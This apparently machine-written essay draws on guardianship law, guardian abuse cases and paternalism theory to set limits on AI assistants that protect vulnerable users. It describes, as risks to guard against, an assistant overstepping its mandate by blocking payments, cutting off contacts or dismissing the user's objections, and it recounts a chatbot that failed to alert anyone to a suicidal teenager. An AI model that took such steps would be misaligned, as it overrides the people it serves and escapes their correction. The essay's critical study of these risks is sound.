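# Limits on AI systems that act to protect a vulnerable person

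## What a protective mandate is and what guardianship law offers

A protective AI system is allowed to take steps to prevent harm to a person it serves, beyond answering that person's requests. That person may have trouble protecting themselves, as an older adult with memory loss or a teenager in distress might. The steps range from showing a warning on a screen to blocking a payment or reporting to the authorities. Somebody has to decide which of these steps the system may take. The closest existing model for that decision is guardianship law, the rules under which courts let one adult make decisions for another.

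The technology is nearly available. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting some ChatGPT subscribers link their bank accounts, a feature that covered more than 12,000 institutions (Quartz, 2026). ChatGPT could read balances and transactions but could not move money. By November, Barrett and Olinger (2026) reported in *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) had begun to make decisions and move money, and that experts wanted limits on them. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* that the bank had asked customers not to give AI assistants their passwords, and had warned that customers might be held responsible for whatever an assistant did with the access. There is also plenty of harm to prevent. Americans aged 60 and over filed more than 200,000 cybercrime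 complaints with the FBI in 2025, with losses of nearly $8 billion, according to Michelle (2026) in *Scammers Are Using AI, Making It Harder For Elders To Peep Fraud*.

### A request for money

Suppose Ida, who is 82 and lives alone, has given an assistant access to her phone, mail and bank account. She receives a message from her grandson Paul's number asking for $3,000 by tonight and asking her not to tell her daughter Helen. Paul has asked for money twice this year, and Ida paid both times. Last month she missed her electricity bill.

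These facts have several possible explanations. Paul may be in trouble and ashamed of it, or he may be draining his grandmother's account. A stranger may have taken over his number. Ida may also know exactly what she is doing and think it's nobody else's business. The assistant cannot tell which explanation is true, and it could respond in several ways.

| Step | What it does to Ida | Whom else it affects |
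|---|---|---|
| Warn Ida that the message resembles a common fraud | Leaves the choice with her, though she may trust Paul less | Paul, if the suspicion is wrong |
| Hold the payment for a day | Takes away control of her money for that day | Paul, who may miss a real deadline |
| Tell Helen | Takes away her privacy | Helen, who now has to do something about it, and Paul |
| Alert the bank | May lead the bank to restrict her account | Bank staff, who must look into it, and Paul |
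| Report Paul to a public agency | May bring an investigator to her door | Paul, who becomes a suspect |
| Block Paul's number | Cuts her off from a grandson, perhaps without her knowledge | Paul, and relatives who reach her through him |

The severity of each action in the table depends on whose position one takes, so the rows don't form a single scale from mild to severe. The report to an agency removes nothing from Ida's account but could do Paul more damage than everything above it in the table. Blocking Paul's number may be a nuisance to him, since he can still visit, but a real loss to Ida if his calls are the best part of her week.

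Ida is the *protected person*, the user whom the system is meant to protect. A *bystander* is anyone else whom the system's actions affect. Helen and the bank clerk are bystanders, and so is Paul, even if he turns out to be a thief. The system's *mandate* specifies which steps it may take, against whom, on what evidence and for how long. A narrow mandate might let an assistant warn Ida about any payment, and hold a payment above $1,000 for 24 hours if the recipient is new. An instruction to "keep Ida safe" is a mandate with no stated limits.

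A mandate has to settle when the system acts, how strongly, and on whom, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Good evidence of fraud may justify some action without settling whether a warning would be enough. Even if a warning would not be enough, that does not mean the system may act against Paul, since holding Ida's own payment might protect her just as well.

### How guardianship works

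Governments have long claimed a power to protect people who cannot protect themselves, which lawyers call *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). According to *Clarifying Parens Patriae* (Dwyer, 2025), English monarchs from at least the thirteenth century assumed wardship of incompetent people, mostly or only those who owned property, to extract rents. The risk that a protector will use the role for profit has therefore existed from the start. The protective version probably dates from the seventeenth century, when jurisdiction passed to the Court of Chancery, which had a general charge to do justice among the king's subjects. Its judges concentrated at first on appointing guardians and preserving wards' property, and later also stepped in against abuse and neglect, including by guardians.

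Horstman (1975), in *Protective Services for the Elderly*, described protective services as guarding older people from themselves and from unscrupulous third parties, and discussed the awkward case of people who do not want the protection. Ida could be in danger from her own actions or from other people, and she might object to help with either.

In the United States, a court can appoint a *guardian* to make personal decisions for an adult, such as where they live and what treatment they receive, or a *conservator* to manage their money and property. Some states use "guardian" for both. The US Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview* gives the usual grounds: the person cannot make critical decisions alone, no alternative is in place, such as a power of attorney (a document in which someone names an agent to act for them), and the person or their resources would be at risk of substantial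 harm if the court did not step in.

Guardianship depends largely on *capacity*, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A diagnosis alone does not establish whether someone has capacity, since a person with dementia may be unable to judge an investment but perfectly able to choose who visits. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Anatomy of a Guardianship* describes a family similar to Ida's. Gloria is 86, has heart failure and dementia, and depends on her son Felipe, who drinks heavily. Her daughter Sonia visits from another state and finds her malnourished and confused, with the bills unpaid and her bank card missing. Enraged, Sonia petitions for guardianship. Instead of starting from Felipe's guilt, the center first asks whether food or medication would restore some of Gloria's strength, which decisions she can still make, and whether Sonia already holds a power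 of attorney that would let her stop any exploitation without a guardianship. If her dementia is mild, Gloria might still manage her basic needs with Sonia's support and aids such as direct deposit and medication reminders.

If the court appoints a guardian, a *full* order gives the guardian all the powers the law allows, while a *limited* order gives only those it lists. The difference matters because guardianship can remove a person's right to make contracts, marry, control their assets, and decide where they live and what medical care they receive. A 1987 Associated Press report, cited by the National Center on Elder Abuse, said that guardianship "unpersons" those it is meant to protect.

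The law sets procedures to protect the person before and after a guardian is appointed. The person must receive written notice, typically 14 days before the hearing. They may have a lawyer, and some states provide one in every case. A neutral investigator may interview them at home. In most states the judge needs clear and convincing evidence to appoint a guardian. After the appointment, a guardian of property files an inventory and regular accounts, and may have to post a bond, a form of insurance that repays the person if money goes missing. Every state has some process for restoring the person's rights, although the National Center on Elder Abuse says that people may not know about it or may not find a lawyer willing to help.

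"Letters of office", court records certifying what a guardian or conservator may do, are about as close as guardianship law comes to the kind of written mandate an AI system would need. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1259* (2019), which followed a model act drafted for all the states, required these letters to state any limits on those powers. A guardian could not act for the person without valid letters, and the court could narrow them at any time. If a stranger claimed to speak for Gloria, a bank clerk could ask to see the letters.

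Within those limits a guardian is a *fiduciary*, someone who must put another person's interests above their own. The Department of Justice notes that guardians owe a duty to the court as well as to the person. *Adult Guardianship*, a policy statement from AARP, the American organization for older people, sets out two standards for a guardian's decisions, to be applied in order. Under *substituted judgment*, the guardian makes the choice the person would be expected to make. If the guardian cannot work out what that is, or if it would cause unreasonable harm, the guardian decides objectively what is in the person's *best interest*. The two standards can lead to different decisions in Ida's case. Her two earlier payments to Paul are evidence of what she would choose, whereas a best-interest judgment might give more weight to the electricity bill.

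Guardianship is supposed to be a last resort, after less restrictive steps. One of these is *supported decision-making*, in which a person chooses people to help them understand, make and communicate their own decisions. The Department of Justice's *Guardianship* guidance also mentions the representative payee, who handles someone's Social Security benefits and nothing else, and the *protective arrangement*, a court order that deals with one specific need, such as a property sale, without creating a guardian. The Washington bill's list of less restrictive alternatives included "appropriate technological assistance", so technology already had a place in this scheme as something that can help a person avoid guardianship. An assistant that explains Paul's message to Ida and helps her check it would easily fit that role, but blocking Paul on its own initiative would bring it closer to acting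 as a guardian.

### Why the law is a useful source

Boeglin (2026) argues in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that developers should look to law for models of good conduct as well as for constraints. Courts have had to settle real disputes with workable answers, while moral philosophers can postpone giving theirs. Statutes and decided cases give an AI system many examples to learn from. And laws made in a democracy have a better claim to legitimacy than rules a company writes for itself.

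Guardianship law is especially relevant because it deals with the relationship at issue, in which one party holds power over another for that person's good, sometimes against their wishes. It has done so for centuries, and court files and investigations record some of what happened, including serious abuse by guardians. Court monitoring varies with state law and resources, and abuse is easier to miss where nobody reviews a guardian's filings, so the record is better evidence of how protection goes wrong than of how often it does.

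The law also offers a way of thinking about Paul. In *Re Eve*, a 1986 case that Dwyer discusses at length, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to let a mother consent to the sterilization of her mentally disabled daughter. The court held that judges may use the protective power only to benefit the person who needs protection, not to relieve those who care for her. Some courts and scholars take a looser view, in which officials give special attention to the dependent person's interests but also weigh other people's. Dwyer prefers the strict view for decisions that a competent adult could make without harming anyone else. The state stops people from harming one another under a separate authority, the *police power*, and must consider everyone's interests when it uses that power.

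Dwyer is writing about governments, but the distinction applies here too. A competent adult may stop taking a grandson's calls without weighing his feelings, and a guardian may sometimes make a similar decision for her. If Sonia became Gloria's guardian and suspected Felipe of harming their mother, she might restrict his visits. Getting Paul's own bank account frozen or having him treated as a criminal is different, because it interferes in his own affairs, where his interests count as well. An assistant's loyalty to Ida explains why it should take her side, but does not give it authority over Paul.

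### Where the comparison breaks

Boeglin's article assumes that AI systems generally should not become guardians, because the role would have them regularly substituting their own judgment for human wishes. Boeglin prefers the model of an agent, who acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control, and who may disregard instructions only in narrow circumstances, generally where the person's capacity has diminished. On this model, Ida's assistant behaves like an agent when it pays the bills she tells it to pay, but it starts to behave like a guardian when it holds back a payment she has ordered, even if the product's terms of service call it something else.

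An agent still may not ignore signs of incapacity. Boeglin describes a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after telling a Character.AI chatbot that he was contemplating it. The chatbot stayed in character, never directed him to help and never alerted a human. Boeglin argues that a human fiduciary would probably have had a duty to notice the boy's condition and stop playing along. Some duty to protect can therefore arise without an appointment, but it is difficult to say how far that duty extends.

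A guardian's wider powers rest on a court's decision, but no court appoints the assistant, and Ida gets no hearing where she can dispute its conclusions about her. Guardians go through a hearing and file accounts with a judge, and they may still act only within the limits of an order. A system without those safeguards has a weaker claim to the same powers, even if its judgment is as good. One could reply that Ida agreed to the arrangement, much as she might have signed a power of attorney, which also needs no judge. Her agreement covers steps that she understood and accepted while she had the capacity to do so, but not steps she never considered. Paul has not agreed to any of the steps.

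Courts and assistants also rely on different evidence. A court may have a clinical evaluation, interviews with the family and an investigator's account of the home, and the National Center on Elder Abuse still warns against relying on a brief, conclusory report. An assistant infers need from messages and transactions. It may have months of them, which gives it an advantage over some guardians, since the center lists limited contact with the person as a warning sign. But even a long record may not show that Ida promised Paul the money over Sunday lunch, or that he has been paying for her groceries.

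Protective software can also make mistakes on a larger scale than a guardian can. In *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, Robinson (2026), writing as chief technology officer of Plaid, which supplies the bank connections, put the number of people who bring personal finance questions to ChatGPT at over 200 million a month. Most of them have not linked an account, and ChatGPT does not police their payments. But if a protective system served that many people and wrongly intervened with one in a thousand each month, it would make 200,000 mistakes a month, nearly as many as the complaints that older Americans filed with the FBI in all of 2025. Each mistake could affect people like Paul and Helen. A bad guardian harms the people in their care, while a bad threshold in widely used software repeats the same error in every household like Ida's before any court has heard of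 the first one. The legal scholar Julie Cohen, whom Boeglin quotes, objects to fiduciary duties for large data companies on related grounds. She argues that the idea presumes human beings who can know one another's needs, and leaves out speed, automaticity and scale.

Boeglin takes the objection seriously but answers that an AI system can learn from fiduciary duties without being a fiduciary in law, and that the rules against conflicts of interest may matter most for the company behind it. Even if the software has no wish to enrich itself, its developer may well have one, and could build in a preference that outsiders would struggle to detect. In Ida's case, the pressure might come from a bank that pays for referrals, or from company lawyers who would rather block ten honest grandsons than risk liability for one thief. Guardianship law at least screens the protector. Under the Washington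 State Legislature's bill, a prospective guardian had to disclose any bankruptcy and any conviction for a felony or a crime of dishonesty, and a corporation could not serve unless it had authority to act as a fiduciary in the state.

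## How human guardians and protective services have gone too far

The disclosures required by the Washington bill would have exposed some of the guardians in *Guardianships* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO selected 20 closed cases in which a court or agency had convicted a guardian or found one liable, and calculated that the guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In six cases, a court had appointed someone with a criminal conviction or serious money problems. In 12, the court had failed to supervise the guardian afterwards. In 11, courts and federal agencies had communicated poorly or not at all about an abusive guardian. The table shows four of the cases.

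| Guardian | What the guardian did | Check that failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri taxi driver | Embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, whom county workers found in the guardian's basement | The court appointed a man with a conviction for armed robbery | Eight years in prison; he had repaid nothing by February 2010 |
| Kansas social worker | Acted as guardian, therapist and landlord at his own group home, where he and his wife abused residents, and paid himself over $102,000 from one resident's inheritance | He filed none of the required accounts, and nobody separated his roles | 30 years in prison |
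| Washington, DC, lawyer | Neglected two clients' affairs while her secretary embezzled nearly $50,000 from them; one client lost her house over unpaid taxes, according to a court complaint | The lawyer went on receiving one client's Social Security benefits for four years after the court learned of the thefts | Suspension from legal practice, no criminal charges |
| Washington State professional guardian | Hid a man's will and filed motions against his written wishes, which generated $20,000 in legal fees | The court appointed her despite $87,000 in tax liens | Disciplinary letters; she was still guardian to 86 adults |

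GAO attributed the thefts to negligence by the lawyer in Washington, DC, who did not steal anything herself. Protective software with no motive to steal could likewise allow theft by failing to safeguard a person's money.

Some guardians could satisfy a check without changing their behavior. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped sending benefits to a North Carolina guardian after he failed to file accounts two years in a row. It resumed the payments when he submitted them, and never told the local court. The guardian misappropriated $332,730 over 14 years. In Colorado, a conservator went three years without reporting his fees, and the court's examiners told the family that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with it.

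GAO investigators also applied for guardian certification in four states, using two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. They succeeded in all four states, and nobody checked the credit history or the Social Security number. GAO had chosen states with lighter requirements, though, and many of its 20 cases for the size of the losses, so neither the applications nor the cases measure how common abuse is. GAO collected hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia but could not find any organization that tracked the total number of guardianships or of complaints about guardians.

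### April Parks in Nevada

April Parks ran a company called A Private Professional Guardian and often made decisions for 50 to 100 people at a time in the Las Vegas area, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges*. She controlled their money, property and medical care. In March 2017 a grand jury charged her with 212 felonies. It accused her of fraudulent billing and of stealing, with her business partner, roughly $559,000 from 150 people between 2011 and 2016. Most of those people had died before the indictment.

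Rudy North, who was 80, and his wife Rennie had spent two years under Parks's guardianship. North said that Parks had taken them from their home without notice or letting them make a phone call, moved them to an assisted living facility in another town, and sold nearly all their possessions. The indictment put their loss at $1,300, which included none of this. Other victims described isolation. Herman Mesloh, who is blind, told the court that he had spent six months cut off from his wife against his will, and Barbara Ann Neely said that Parks had separated her from family and friends, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars*.

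Several checks on guardianship failed together in southern Nevada. Barbara Buckley directs the Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada, which represents people facing guardianship. In *Written Testimony of Barbara E. Buckley, Esq* (2018), she told a Senate committee that judges in the area had appointed guardians without notifying the person, often when the person didn't need one. The person was often the only party without a lawyer. If relatives objected, the guardian could fight them in court and bill the person's estate. Some cases stayed open for years without any report on the person or their money.

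The court was in no position to notice. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Courts, lawmakers working on protection for weakest citizens* describes another Las Vegas case, in which two successive guardians filed no report during a five-year guardianship and the court missed it. The judges in charge said that they lacked money, staff and authority. In May 2015 the county's court had 8,737 open adult guardianship cases, according to the Nevada Supreme Court's *Final Report* (2016). After the state's chief justice asked courts to study their backlogs, the same court counted 2,805 in September 2016. Many of the files were probably already out of date, since thousands of people are unlikely to have recovered their capacity or died in 16 months. The court probably did not know which of the people it was supposed to be protecting were still alive.

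Reading the files more carefully would have helped only to a limited extent, because Parks wrote them. More than half of the 212 charges against her were for offering false documents for filing (74) or perjury (58). She entered the equivalent of a no-contest plea to exploitation, theft and perjury, and in January 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison and ordered her to pay almost $560,000 in restitution. Her office manager received seven to 18 years and her husband two to five, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Ex-appointed guardian gets prison in Nevada elder*.

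### Rebecca Fierle in Florida

The most serious harm in Rebecca Fierle's case came from a medical decision. By July 2019, judges in 13 Florida counties had appointed her to care for about 450 older people, according to Bay News 9's *Watchdog county probe raises questions about Florida guardian* (2019). If she had worked alone and full-time, or 2,000 hours a year, she would have had less than five hours a year for each person.

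Stephen Stryker, 74, depended on a feeding tube because he had difficulty swallowing. His guardian, Rebecca Fierle, could not find a nursing home to manage his care, so she ordered staff to plug the tube, ABC Action News reported. She then asked doctors at a Tampa hospital for a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to revive a patient whose heart or breathing stops. Stryker choked to death at the hospital days later. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Guardian Rebecca Fierle-Santoian arrested and charged* (2020) reports that state investigators found he had not wanted the order and had said several times that he wanted to live.

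In Florida, a guardian needed a judge's approval to sell the person's house, borrow money against their property or start divorce proceedings for them. The Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2020) explains that the same guardian could sign a do-not-resuscitate order without asking anyone. Under the law, guardians were supposed to consider the person's wishes, but no judge had to check whether Fierle had done so before the order took effect. Florida began to require court approval for these orders in July 2020.

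Between January 2009 and June 2019, the Florida guardian Rebecca Fierle billed the hospital group AdventHealth $3.96 million for services to 682 patients and did not tell the court, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Embattled guardian accused of improperly billing AdventHealth nearly $4M*. Auditors found that the hospital paid her $130 an hour while she charged the same patients $65 an hour for the same services, and that only a third of the patients were under court-ordered guardianship (ABC Action News, *New audit shows AdventHealth paid embattled guardian Rebecca Fierle nearly $4 million*). Court clerks in Florida audit guardians' accounts, but the Orange County clerks had not told judges about unauthorized fees (WKMG, *Audit finds missteps in Orange County clerk of courts handling of guardianship*, 2021). A guardian paid by a hospital has a reason to do what suits the hospital,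 and the judges could not weigh that conflict because they did not know about it.

Fierle's trial ended in a hung jury. She later pleaded no contest to neglect of an elderly person, and in 2023 a judge gave her four years' probation, during which she may not work closely with people who need assistance. ABC Action News' *Former guardian Rebecca Fierle sentenced to 4 years probation* quoted a supporter who called her one of the best guardians he had ever worked with, "despite her large caseload." He may well have meant it, because a guardian can seem competent and kind to colleagues who never see what happens to a ward in a Tampa hospital.

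### Overreach within the law

Parks and Fierle ended up in criminal court, but a guardian can hold far too much power without breaking any law. The singer Britney Spears came under an involuntary conservatorship in 2008 and was still under it 13 years later, when the documentary *Framing Britney Spears* examined how a successful entertainer could also be legally incapacitated. By then, her supporters had formed a movement to end the arrangement. Capacity varies from one decision to the next, so someone might need help with a contract but not with choosing her friends. Spears's conservatorship gave others general control over her affairs, and her case raised doubts about the periodic reviews meant to check whether she still needed it.

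Courts have long been able to limit the powers they give guardians. Idaho appears to have passed the first limited guardianship law in 1976, and more than forty states had such laws by 1987. Yet judges seldom seem to use them. Kohn and English gathered the available figures in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships* (2022). In a study of guardianship for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in Washington, DC, at least 84% of the guardianships granted from 2015 through 2017 were full and permanent. A 2014 survey of 4,000 files in ten Iowa counties found that limited orders made up 1% of adult guardianships and 2% of adult conservatorships.

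These figures come from only two places, and neither set describes older people like Ida very well. In the Iowa survey, 62% of the appointments were for intellectual disabilities and only 10% for Alzheimer's disease or dementia. But Kohn and English think this mix makes the result worse, because people with significant intellectual disabilities can generally make at least some decisions with support. The near-total absence of limited orders therefore suggests that courts were removing rights unnecessarily.

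The main explanation given for overly broad guardianships is paperwork. Someone asking a court for full guardianship only has to request every power that state law allows, while someone asking for limited guardianship has to work out which powers are necessary and list them. The full request is less work for a tired daughter or a busy lawyer, even if neither wants control over the person's whole life.

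Schools sometimes encourage parents to seek guardianship so that somebody can consent to a disabled student's staying in school past 18. A limited guardian could give that consent, with authority only over school decisions and only until school ends, but the parents may get a full guardianship that lasts for life. Judges may also give a guardian powers in advance because the person has dementia that will probably get worse. The 2017 model act on which Washington based its bill prohibits this by allowing courts to grant only the powers that the person needs at the time. The act also requires anyone who asks for full powers to explain why limited ones would not do, because Kohn and English, who helped draft it, had concluded that telling courts to prefer limited orders was not enough.

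A full guardianship order lets a dishonest or careless guardian do more damage than a limited one would, though it does no damage by itself if the guardian leaves most of the powers unused. Parks could sell the Norths' possessions because she controlled their property as well as their care. A guardian with authority over only their medical appointments could not have done so.

### Whether stronger protection makes people safer

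Guardians may still prevent more harm than they cause. The cases above were in the news or in GAO's files because something had gone wrong, so they cannot settle the question. Court files also do not record the thefts that honest guardians prevented by watching the account.

Comparing everyone who has a guardian with everyone who does not would also be misleading. People under guardianship are likely to be frailer and already in more danger, so more of them might die or lose money even if every guardian were excellent. A fair test has to compare people who were in similar danger, some with a guardian and some with less intervention. Most states could not start such a comparison from their own records. In January 2020 Florida had 515 registered professional guardians, and the state agency that oversees them did not know how many people they served.

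Buckley's testimony offers some indirect evidence. Nevada began giving a lawyer to everyone who faced guardianship, and in the first full year Buckley's office took 907 cases and closed 146. In 40% of the closed cases, the court denied the guardianship or the family avoided it. In another 19%, the lawyers persuaded the court to end an existing guardianship because the person no longer needed one.

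These percentages leave out the hundreds of cases that stayed open, many of which probably led to a guardianship that continued. The 40% comes to about 58 people, or 6% of the year's cases. Buckley's figures still suggest that some people were about to lose their rights for no good reason and that a lawyer could prevent it. They do not cover what happened to those 58 people afterwards, and the result would look worse if several of them lost their savings to fraud the next year.

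Outside intervention has rescued some people, including some from their own guardians. County workers found the man in the Missouri taxi driver's basement. In Las Vegas, a bank investigator raised the alarm about Patience Bristol, a guardian who went to prison for stealing at least $200,000 from four people in her care. Neither the workers nor the investigator needed control over the victim's life to help. The investigator had access to account records and someone to tell. For Ida, the equivalent might be an assistant that notices an odd pattern of withdrawals and shows it to her.

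A stronger step is easiest to justify when the loss would be immediate and permanent. If a stranger is using Paul's number, Ida's $3,000 could be gone tonight, and a warning that she ignores would not save it. Stronger steps also do harm, which is often harder to see because it falls on the person later, out of the protector's sight. North lost his home, and Stryker lost the chance of being revived. Both losses happened through the guardian's power, so giving the guardian more power would not have made either man safer.

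A designer therefore should not assume that a step protects Ida better because it takes more decisions away from her. Supporting that claim requires comparing what happens to people like her after the step with what happens to similar people after a milder one. A count of the payments the assistant blocked would not provide that comparison.

### What a mandate has to block

The criminal and lawful cases share the same mechanisms: broad default powers, isolation, self-dealing, control over what reviewers see, and no easy way out. An AI system could reproduce all of these except self-dealing without anyone involved wanting to do harm. Self-dealing requires someone to gain, but that could be a person rather than the software, and they need not have planned it.

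An AI assistant could get broad powers through its setup screen. Suppose Helen installs the assistant for her mother, Ida, and can either press "allow all" or go through 30 permissions one at a time. She will probably press "allow all", for the same reason that families ask courts for full guardianship. The company may also switch on payment blocking for every user over 80, in case they need it later. To prevent this, a mandate can start with no powers over Ida and require anyone who adds a power to justify it by what she needs now.

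Parks isolated people by moving them and keeping visitors away. Guardians in Nevada now have less freedom to do this. Software might isolate Ida one block at a time. It blocks Paul's number after the request for money, then silences a neighbor who keeps asking her for loans and an old friend whose messages contain too many links. Each block might be defensible, but together they cut her off from the people who might have noticed that something was wrong with the assistant. Limits on individual blocks would not prevent this, so the mandate also has to limit how much of her contact with other people the system can remove in total.

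Fierle's self-dealing involved a second payer the court did not know about. Referral fees could put an assistant's developer in the same position, but a conflict of interest can also arise without a secret payment. If a company reports every blocked payment as "fraud prevented" and rewards its engineers when the number rises, the engineers will tend to build a system that blocks more. The company would then have a better figure for its annual report, and Ida would find it harder to spend her own money even though nobody had stolen from her.

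Control over the record may be the hardest of these problems to see. Parks had to lie to the court to hide what she was doing, but an assistant could mislead a reviewer with a log in which every line is true. The log would show Paul's message, the words that matched a known fraud, and the blocked payment, but not anything Ida had promised him over lunch. Once the assistant has blocked the payment, no one will be able to tell from the log whether Paul was honest. If the company counts only proven mistakes, the system can look nearly perfect while wrongly blocking payments to many honest grandsons. Reviewers need evidence from outside the system, and could start by phoning both Ida and Paul.

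Buckley told the senators about a woman whose neighbors had been looking after her as she grew frail. A guardian removed her from her home. One neighbor went to court to object, but the court had canceled the hearing because nobody had filed an opposition. The woman's son eventually became her guardian, but by then her money was gone and she was too diminished to go home. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Ensuring Trust* (2018) cited an American Bar Association study that found that guardianship is generally permanent, and that an unknown number of adults remain under it although they no longer need it or never did.

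An assistant could take away Ida's means of ending its protection more quickly than a court could. Fraudsters often coach their victims to insist that everything is fine, so a designer might reasonably train the system to be suspicious when Ida says she knows what she is doing. The system then treats firmer objections as stronger evidence that somebody is manipulating her. If it also handles her phone and mail, her complaint to the company has to pass through the assistant she is complaining about. She needs a way to switch off its powers without convincing it, and the powers need an end date in case she never finds the switch.

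## How sure a system must be before it acts

An off switch and an end date limit how long an assistant can go on being wrong about Ida, but the mandate must also set how much evidence the assistant needs before it intervenes. It needs evidence that serious harm is likely and that Ida cannot deal with it by her own choice. A fraud detector provides evidence only of likely harm. It might give a 95% probability that a stranger is using Paul's number, but Ida, once warned, might phone Paul and keep her money.

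### Danger and the ability to deal with it

The grounds for guardianship already separate risk from incapacity. The Washington State Legislature's *Basis for appointment of guardian for adult* requires more than a significant risk of harm. The person must also be unable to meet essential needs because they cannot weigh information or make or communicate decisions, even with support or technology. A mountaineer runs a significant risk of harm but does not need a guardian. A woman with advanced dementia who lives safely with a capable husband may not need one either.

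The statute adds that age, eccentricity, poverty or a medical diagnosis is not enough on its own. The judge has to see that the person has managed badly over time. Ida's one missed electricity bill would be weak evidence of that, and her two payments to Paul may show only that she is fond of him.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an influential account of why the second finding matters. *Paternalism* means interfering with someone against their will for their own good. *Soft paternalism* allows this only when the person's choice is not voluntary enough to count as their own, while *hard paternalism* sometimes allows it even when a competent adult knows what they are doing. Feinberg took the soft view in *Legal Paternalism* (1971). His conclusion, as quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, was that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary",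 or when the state must step in temporarily to find out whether it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates temporary intervention with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would hold him back by force until someone can establish whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has to let him go, though a hard paternalist might continue to hold him back.

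For Ida, the equivalent is a short hold on the $3,000 while the assistant asks whether she has spoken to Paul and whether she knows that strangers can take over a phone number. If she understands the risk and still wants to pay, the hold ends, even if the assistant expects Paul to waste the money. According to *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012), how voluntary a choice is depends on how well informed and calm the person is, how well they reason, and how free they are from manipulation and pressure. Paul's message is worrying by these criteria because it sets a deadline and asks for secrecy, which have nothing to do with Ida being 82.

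Grill also argues that it may be reasonable to assume at first that extremely self-destructive behavior is involuntary. But observers who keep calling a choice involuntary only because its consequences are bad, whatever the person's state of mind, are imposing their own standards. This mistake would be easy to build into software. An assistant would make it if it took Ida's wish to send the money as proof that she was confused about sending it.

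Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks that Feinberg's defense of voluntary choice fails. Arneson considers an absolute ban on hard paternalism fanatical, because the interference can be very slight and the good at stake enormous. That seems right in some cases. If a ten-minute delay would save Ida's house, it is hard to insist that her right to act immediately must take priority.

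Arneson's argument depends on knowing that the interference is slight and the benefit real, though, and an assistant often won't know either. Grill thinks the most promising case against paternalism is the practical one that people who interfere for someone's good are often selfish or incompetent, especially in institutions, and set bad precedents. That case is stronger for software, which can repeat one error in thousands of homes. The soft view is therefore a sensible default for a protective system, even if its designer agrees with Arneson philosophically.

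### When more is at stake

In Feinberg's later work, as Arneson explains, a choice has to be "voluntary enough", and the standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. Oddly, this means a patient might count as capable of agreeing to a safe, life-saving operation but incapable of refusing it, because refusing is more dangerous, even though both decisions require understanding the same facts.

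In *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, Pugh (2024) avoids part of this problem by separating a person's ability to make a decision from the evidence that they have it. A riskier decision can justify a more careful check of that ability without requiring more of it. On this view, Ida needs to understand much the same things to send $30 as to send $30,000, including who is asking and whether she is likely to get the money back. The assistant may check her understanding more carefully before the larger payment.

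A check ends once Ida answers the questions, and her payment then goes through. If the assistant instead required greater ability for larger sums, she might never meet the standard, however well she answered.

### Calculating the threshold

The amount of evidence a step needs depends on what the system gains by acting correctly and what it costs to act wrongly. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and that Ida would not deal with it herself. If so, acting brings a benefit *b* compared with doing nothing. If not, acting has a cost *c*. The expected benefit is *p* × *b* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*, so acting is better than doing nothing when

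*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a warning would do 19 units of good in a real emergency and one unit of harm in a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The assistant should warn Ida even though most such warnings would be wrong. If the good and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong step does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 75%.

Stronger steps usually do more harm when they are wrong, but they may also do more good when they are right, so comparing them only with doing nothing can set the threshold for acting too low. Suppose that holding Ida's payment brings a benefit of 23 in a real emergency and a harm of 5 in a false one. A hold beats doing nothing whenever *p* is above 18%. But the assistant could also just warn her, with a benefit of 19 and a harm of 1. Compared with the warning, the hold adds 4 units of benefit and 4 of harm, so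 it is the better choice only when *p* is above 50%. A designer who never compares the two will have the assistant hold payments when *p* is between 18% and 50%, where a warning would be better.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar result without algebra in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), which decided how strong the evidence must be before a state can commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides. In an ordinary dispute over money, they share that risk about equally, so the more probable account wins, which means a threshold of 50%. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of the risk by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

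In Addington v. Texas (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. This standard falls between preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court found the lower standard too weak because a person wrongly confined stands to lose much more than the state does, and a jury might commit someone over a few isolated instances of odd behavior. It found the higher standard too strict because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet it and leaving a seriously ill person untreated also does harm. The Court did not express its standard as a percentage. A threshold of 75%, for example, would imply that a wrongful commitment is three times as bad as a missed one.

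The Court reasoned in part that doctors, relatives and friends would have continuing opportunities to correct a wrongful commitment. The unread guardianship files in Las Vegas are a reason to doubt that such correction happens by itself. The harm from a protective system's mistake depends heavily on how the mistake ends. A 24-hour hold expires even if nobody notices the error, whereas a block on Paul's number lasts until somebody finds it.

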